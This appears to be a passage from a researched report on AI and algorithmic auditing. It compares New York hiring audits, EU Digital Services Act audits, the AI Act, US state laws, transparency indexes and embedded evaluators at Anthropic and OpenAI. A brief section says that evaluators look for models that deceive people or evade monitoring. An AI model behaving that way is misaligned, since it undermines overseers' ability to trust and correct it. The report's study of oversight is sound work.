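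Gerchick and colleagues' most important enforcement proposal is to require employers to register an audit before they use a covered tool. The city could then see which registrations had expired without waiting for a complaint. But an employer that considers its tool exempt would still not register an audit. To end null compliance, the city would also have to make employers declare the tools they consider exempt and explain why, so that an inspector could check a sample of those claims.

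## Audit duties in Europe and in newer American laws

In New York, outsiders can't tell which employers must have an audit. By contrast, the European Commission publishes a list of the companies that must have one under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). The list covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and each must have an independent audit every year. In its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG compared the second round of reports and could identify two listed platforms, Temu and XNXX, that had not published theirs by December 2025.

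Many of the audited duties concern algorithms. The largest platforms must offer at least one recommender system that doesn't profile users, open their data to researchers and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to human rights. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, to the list of services with such duties. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million EU users and has until the end of December to comply (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

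### Who chooses the DSA's auditors, and what they check

Each year the platform assesses its own risks and hires an auditor. The auditor gives an opinion on each obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Where the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then publishes its risk assessment, the audit, and an implementation report on what it will do about the recommendations.

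The platform chooses the auditor and undergoes the audit "at its own expense" (Google, *DSA Audit Implementation Report*, 2025). The same arrangement led factory auditors in Gujarat to file false reports. The large platforms already pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee, so the EU could collect the auditors' pay the same way and assign the auditors itself.

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. Holznagel (2025) read most of the reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that the auditors avoided interpreting the law. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Where the law is vague, EY's report on Facebook cites "management's definition", and an audit that accepts such definitions checks whether Facebook follows its own rules. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently"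 post clearly illegal content. Facebook's definition of "frequently" starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block.

The auditors also tested little. To check one duty, EY looked at a notice of illegal content submitted to Facebook and confirmed that the sender got a receipt. Holznagel saw no sign of broader tests, such as sending many notices and recording what happened to them. For YouTube, EY inspected the recommender system's documentation and code and confirmed that they matched the parameters YouTube had published. But it expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their audits. These auditors had a legal right to data that most outside researchers never see, so lack of access does not explain why they tested so little.

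Part of the difficulty lies in the law, because nobody had assessed "systemic risks" under it before and there were no settled benchmarks. Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpret the law themselves will sometimes disagree, but considers this an advantage because several interpretations can help regulators and companies settle on one.

### What the published rounds concluded

KPMG's figures for individual obligations look encouraging:

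| Opinion | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Even so, 19 of the 23 platforms and search engines in the 2025 round got a negative overall opinion, because a negative opinion on one obligation is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. If each of 60 obligations had an independent 6% chance of failing, 98% of platforms would fail at least one. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform complies. The most common failure in 2025 was not promptly telling people who reported content what the platform had decided and how to appeal. On that duty, 43% of opinions were negative.

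The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The percentages in each column add up to 100, so they must leave out the obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, which were often the contested ones. On the duty to identify systemic risks, auditors gave a fully positive opinion in 32% of the 2025 reports and no opinion in 18%. KPMG also audits some of these platforms, so it is partly assessing its own work. Its report found no negative opinions on recommender systems in 2025, compared with 13% to 25% the year before, depending on the obligation. Auditors had said so little about algorithms in the first round that the drop may be due more to better paperwork than to changes in the systems.

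When auditors reach no conclusion, it is usually because the Commission is already investigating. The main accounting firms belong to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold an opinion in many such cases, on the grounds that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook in the first round for this reason. Holznagel finds no legal basis for the practice and points out that an independent check would be most useful for these duties. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors mainly fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

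The social media company X changed auditors after its first, FTI Consulting, concluded that X had broken its duties on systemic risk. FTI gave this opinion even though the Commission was investigating the same question. X had told FTI, for example, that it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce the assessment. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the open investigation, and hired BDO for the second round. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. It gave only positive opinions on the other duties, some with comments.

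Switching auditors is legal, and other EU audit rules require it periodically. One case doesn't prove that auditors in general soften their reports to keep clients. Wikipedia kept its auditor, which gave it no negative opinions in the first round but the highest share of any platform in the second. FTI has stayed critical elsewhere. In the third round, which companies began publishing in late November 2026, it rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected the site's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But Pornhub still has no site-wide age checks, so a negative opinion alone did not change its conduct.

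### Researchers' access and the Commission's cases

The DSA requires platforms to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, without needless obstacles. Since October 2025, it has also let researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks. This access could let researchers avoid the closed accounts and restrictive terms of service that have hampered outside tests.

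KPMG found no negative opinions on researchers' access in the 2025 reports, though it noted that testing was limited and that investigations were still open. Shortly after those reports came out, on 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. This was the first decision that a company had broken the DSA. The other two breaches were selling blue checkmarks that misled users about who was behind an account and keeping a public archive of advertisements that was incomplete and hard to use (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer get the data independently, and X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles.

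All three breaches concern transparency, and outsiders can check whether X has fixed them. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing them (BSS, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026), so the deadline falls in mid-January 2027. X and its owner, Elon Musk, have also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the court has not yet ruled. In September the US Department of Justice announced that the American government wanted to join the case on their side (*United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

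The Commission's other cases have moved slowly, but they are starting to address the systemic risks that auditors avoided. By January 2026, KPMG counted 58 requests for information, which had led to 15 investigations. Three of those had ended, two with binding commitments and one with the fine on X. The Commission has since fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal and unsafe products. In November 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over the "rabbit hole" effect of its recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

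A preliminary finding against Meta over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram followed on 3 December. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that Meta had identified this risk itself and that it stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four yearly risk reports. Meta can still contest the finding. If it stands, Meta recorded the problem for years in compulsory self-assessments that did not give it enough reason to solve it. The fine, which could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover, is a much stronger reason.

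### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, along with credit scoring, school admissions and several others. The provider of a high-risk system must examine its training data for possible bias, document how the system works, and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

In most cases the provider makes that assessment itself. An outside body takes part when the provider of some biometric systems hasn't fully applied recognised technical standards, and when the AI is in a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside approval. The software firm in the hiring example would therefore do a first-party audit. It would have to enter the tool in a public EU database, but it wouldn't have to publish its test results. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio.

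Several duties continue after release:

- The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan.
- A substantial modification requires a new assessment.
- The employer must monitor the tool, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system.
- The provider must report serious incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died.

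A "serious incident" includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that illegally discriminates could qualify. This discrimination can be harder to notice than a medical device injuring a patient in front of a doctor, because each rejection looks ordinary. Incident reports on discrimination will therefore probably depend on how well providers and employers monitor selection rates.

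The Act also partly addresses null compliance. As adopted in 2024, it required a provider that considered its tool exempt from the high-risk rules to document its reasons and register the tool anyway, a declaration that New York does not require.

These duties do not apply yet. Those for hiring and similar uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

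The Commission's main argument for the delay was that companies could not prepare properly. The technical standards that would turn the Act's general requirements into specific tests were late, and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce it. The argument has some merit, because DSA auditors who had no benchmarks fell back on checking documents, and providers assessing themselves without standards might do the same. Smaller firms would also have paid for advice that the standards could soon make obsolete.

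Digital rights groups objected that people would face high-risk systems for longer without the Act's protection, and that the delay rewarded companies that had not prepared. The delay also exempts more systems, because a private company's high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, and its provider would have a reason to avoid a redesign, even one that made the tool fairer. The EU's existing laws against discrimination apply in the meantime, but they don't require anyone to test a tool in advance.

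### American laws on discrimination

Newer state laws on AI in hiring mostly require notices instead of audits. Since January 2026, an Illinois law, HB 3773, has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. The law also forbids using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups and requires employers to disclose their use of AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). It does not require employers to measure discriminatory effects, so an employer that never tests its tool may break the law without knowing it. New York City does require a measurement, but sets no standard for the result.

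Illinois's draft rules come closer than most to covering changes made to a system after its release. They would require employers to notify staff within 30 days of adopting a new or substantially updated system and to keep records of its use for four years, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The state postponed work on the rules in June 2026, so employers must currently give notice without any detail about how to do it.

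From October 2027, Connecticut's SB5 will require employers to give notices that name the tool and describe its purpose, the data it analyses and the source of that data. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to give applicants the main reasons for a rejection. The law requires no audit, but it lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. A careful record of testing might help an employer's defence, which could encourage employers to test unless they expect a bad result.

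Colorado went furthest, then scaled back its law before it took effect. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies that use AI in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to assess each system's impact once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Legislators first postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the act with SB 26-189, which drops the impact assessments and relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. The new law is due to start in January 2027.

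Few of these laws address who is competent to audit AI. California has taken up that question in two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813. Belsky (2026) reported in October that the state was "moving to create independent oversight" of AI in workplaces, although the article's headline, *California creates independent AI auditors, but questions remain*, describes the auditors as already created. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. It would not have required any employer to hire an auditor. New York's DCWP, by contrast, does not approve auditors.

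SB 813, as first drafted, would have let private bodies designated by the state certify AI developers, who could then cite the certificate as a defence in some injury lawsuits. Such a defence could save developers a lot of money, so they would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

### A lawsuit that needs no audit law

*Mobley v. Workday* rests on ordinary discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the hiring software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its tools. Workday argued that the employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim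 proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over nationwide.

The latest ruling in the Workday case, which Gao and colleagues cite, came in June 2026 and allowed class-action claims over race, sex and age to go ahead. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated.

New York's law doesn't regulate the companies that build hiring tools, but the case could put pressure on them. One provider's tools may screen applicants for thousands of employers, so a single judgment could cost far more than the city's fines. But the pressure is slow and uneven. More than three years have passed without a verdict, and Mobley could sue only because he suspected that software had caused his rejections.

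### Audits for catastrophic risk

Another Illinois law, SB 315, does require independent audits, but for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The law was signed in July 2026 and covers the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of such developers. The audits begin in 2028. Until then, outside checks on these companies in the United States depend mainly on voluntary agreements with evaluators.

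Illinois requires an independent audit of the company that develops the model, but not of an employer that uses it to reject applicants. The audit would examine the developer's precautions against rare disasters, so a good result would not show that a hiring tool built on the model is fair. Fairness in hiring depends largely on the employer's instructions, cut-off and applicants.

### The laws side by side

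| Law | Property covered | Auditor | Trigger for a new check | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection rates by sex and race | Independent auditor, usually hired by the employer or vendor | One year since the last audit | Summary of results | Up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Platforms' legal duties, including transparency and systemic risk | Firm that the platform chooses and pays | Every year | Risk assessment, audit and implementation report | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
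| EU, AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | Data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight | Provider itself in most cases, outside body in some | Substantial modification | Database entry without test results | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Discriminatory effect and notice | None | None | Notice of AI use | Civil rights claims |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Catastrophic risk | Independent auditor | Every year | Developer's safety framework | Civil penalties |
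| Federal discrimination law, as in *Mobley v. Workday* | Unequal treatment or effect | None, though each side may hire experts | A lawsuit | Court records, partly confidential | Damages and court orders |

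## What developers disclose voluntarily, and what their staff report

Where the law requires little disclosure, developers decide what to publish about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt into products such as hiring tools. The best record of those decisions is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team of university researchers has published three times since October 2023.

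### How the Index scores developers

The Index has 100 indicators, and a developer gets one point for each it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides them into three domains. "Upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. "Model" indicators cover its properties, tests and release, and "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and with what effects. One of the original indicators is whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024).

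The researchers collect information about each company, score it, and let the company respond before they publish. Companies earn points for disclosure rather than good conduct, so a developer could earn a point by publishing an embarrassing bias test, while a developer with a fairer model that published nothing would not. The researchers don't verify most of what companies disclose.

### Three editions

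The average score was 37 for ten companies in 2023, 58 for 14 companies in May 2024, and 41 for 13 companies in December 2025, the most recent edition. Six companies appear in all three.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

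Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include unpublished information. Companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of these disclosures were easy to make. For example, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data.

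The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 overstates how much individual companies' scores fell, because the researchers scored a different set of companies. Five that had averaged 63 in 2024 dropped out, and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The nine companies in both editions fell only from 55 to 49 on average, but that average includes large gains by IBM, which rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses and rose from 56 to 72. The other seven all fell, from an average of 54 to 39.

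Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was also harder to score well on than the 2024 edition. It added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them, and it set stricter standards for several existing indicators, so a company that disclosed the same information as in 2024 could have lost points. Six companies didn't submit a report in 2025, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. Those six averaged 25, compared with 54 for the seven that did submit one. Mistral, which submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, dropped from 55 to 18. Some of these low scores may reflect the lack of a submitted report rather than new secrecy.

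The clearest evidence that disclosure can lapse comes from companies that stopped disclosing specific information, and it doesn't depend on the indicators. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and Wan and colleagues found similar reversals at other companies. The 2024 edition came out about seven months after the first, while press coverage was fresh, and the next took another 19 months. This timing fits the idea that companies disclose less once attention fades, but nobody measured attention. Copyright lawsuits also advanced in that period, which gave companies another reason to withhold information about training data.

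Who a company sells to may explain some of the differences in scores. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers in 2025, sell mainly to businesses, which can ask questions before they sign a contract. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as business-focused, scored only 39. Five of the largest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

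Developers also increasingly share information privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release. It describes progress as uneven and warns that private disclosure can't replace public disclosure.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Private disclosure was most extensive in late 2026, when two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, had already run a smaller exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

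In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements, using EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

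| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
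| Other limits on publication | No veto by Anthropic | Nothing from staff discussions unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens this to contract work, which would make it a second-party audit.

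OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

Some terms protect the assessors' independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing power, equipment and workspace, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is sensible for a security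 hole that attackers could exploit, but an unfair hiring tool would go on rejecting applicants in the meantime.

### An outside check on Anthropic's account

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what an outside reviewer's access to unpublished material can add. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's admission there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

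Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its expectations for future models, not its observations of current ones, so the timing doesn't prove that the review changed Anthropic's mind.

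METR's own estimate is also uncertain. Most of its team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation compares how quickly scores on a combined set of benchmarks rose before and after October 2025, and gives a ratio of 1.9. Other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

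Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to give the committee the unredacted report but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

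METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and on a version of the report with five passages missing from the public version. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public version that the updated review anticipated.

### Assurance levels, and what carries over to fairness

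These assessments mainly concern safety. The evaluators look for models that deceive people, evade monitoring or speed up AI research. None of the announced projects is designed to measure whether a model treats groups equally, though some of their methods could help fairness auditors.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

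- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, as of January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It is not yet feasible.
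- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

METR's work at Anthropic shows why a single label may not describe a whole audit. METR interviewed researchers and saw far more than most outsiders do, but it worked from the company's records and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

At the lowest level of a similar scale for hiring audits, the auditor might receive a table of selection rates from the vendor. At the next level, the auditor would extract the applications and outcomes from the employer's own system, and examine the cut-off and what recruiters did with the scores. At the top level, the auditor could rule out altered or missing records. New York City's published audits would be easier to interpret if each one included its level, since audits of invented data and of real decisions can produce the same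 impact ratio.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically if an assumption no longer holds. Facchini similarly proposes repeating an audit when the model changes, but under Brundage and colleagues' rule, a new cut-off could also end a hiring audit's validity. METR and Apollo Research have the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions, and the same right would be just as useful in hiring audits.

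Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence applies less well to fairness audits. Details of how a laboratory speeds up its research might help a competitor, but women's and men's selection rates probably wouldn't. Fairness auditors do have to protect applicants' personal data. They also need the employer's cooperation, because an evaluator inside OpenAI can't see whom an employer rejected. Several of the people proposing the levels work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would do such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal.

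### What staff and auditors report

Employees can see things that companies don't disclose, such as whether anyone acts on an ethics team's advice. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies, and found that stated policies often had little connection with what the companies did.

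The workers described three obstacles. Companies organised their work around product launches, so ethics reviews that might delay a launch were unwelcome. Managers rewarded progress they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on to persuade other teams. Raising a problem therefore carried considerable personal risk, especially for workers from marginalised groups. Interviews like these can explain how a promise of fairness goes unfulfilled inside a company, but they can't show how common the problem is, and frustrated workers may be more willing to talk.

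Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed auditors in *Who Audits the Auditors?* They listed 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits, collected 152 anonymous survey responses, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. If the survey went to all 438 people, about 35% replied. The paper's recommendations include compulsory independent audits against clear standards, notices to the people affected, publication of key findings, and some way to evaluate or accredit auditors. Auditors' support for publication and accreditation, which would expose their own work to scrutiny, is more informative than their support for compulsory audits, which would bring them business.

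Later studies are no larger. Pant and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 AI practitioners for *Ethics in the Age of AI* and found that most were reasonably familiar with AI ethics, mainly because of rules at work. Privacy and security was the principle they knew best. Ojewale and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed 435 tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. Many of the tools help set standards or evaluate a system, but few help auditors discover harms or get anyone to act on the results. None of these samples was random, so their percentages don't describe the whole profession.

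Staff can also misjudge what they see. Brinsa describes informal polls at Anthropic in which employees estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster still has to wait for the results. A survey that asked staff whether their products had become fairer could have the same weakness, and an auditor would still have to test the products.

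In 2020, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether most AI systems in use by 2030 would follow ethical principles focused primarily on the public good. Of the 602 who answered, 68% said no, according to results published in June 2021. With about four years to go, the record mostly supports that forecast. Transparency scores have fallen from their peak, few New York employers have published audits, and the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. But the participants were not a random sample of experts, and "focused primarily on the public good" is too vague for anyone to determine in 2030 which side was right.

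### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The personal risk that ethics workers described in 2023 became a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

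The three researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because they haven't seen the evidence from the investigation. The two accounts may also overlap, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. The question would then be whether the rule, or the punishment, was reasonable.

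Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious with outsiders. That could weaken the assessments OpenAI announced five weeks later, which depend partly on conversations with its staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system often fails. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, but gives the company some control over what its staff can reveal.

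### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a company look accountable without holding it to account. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warn that an inadequate audit can provide false assurance that a company is following laws and norms. Such an audit can be worse than none if customers and regulators stop asking questions. The New York audit that used randomly generated scores is an extreme example from hiring.

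*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) makes a similar charge against embedded evaluators. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but examiners have a legal right to enter a bank.

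METR's findings, published after SE Gyges wrote, are some evidence against the strongest version of this charge. An evaluator that existed only to reassure the public would hardly have reported that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's warning threshold, or that its own report lacked most of the best evidence. But the findings don't resolve the point about authority, since Anthropic could still end METR's access, and METR could not make the company accept a conclusion.

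Defenders of voluntary disclosure reply that even an imperfect statement gives outsiders something to check. Researchers knew that AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing its energy use only because it had disclosed it before. Gerchick and colleagues could show the weaknesses of New York's audits because employers had published them, and critics could compare OpenAI's pilot with what Altman had promised. In each case, though, someone outside the company had to do the checking and had something to compare the statement with. Transluce has promised to make that easier by reporting what access it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected Transluce's conclusions.
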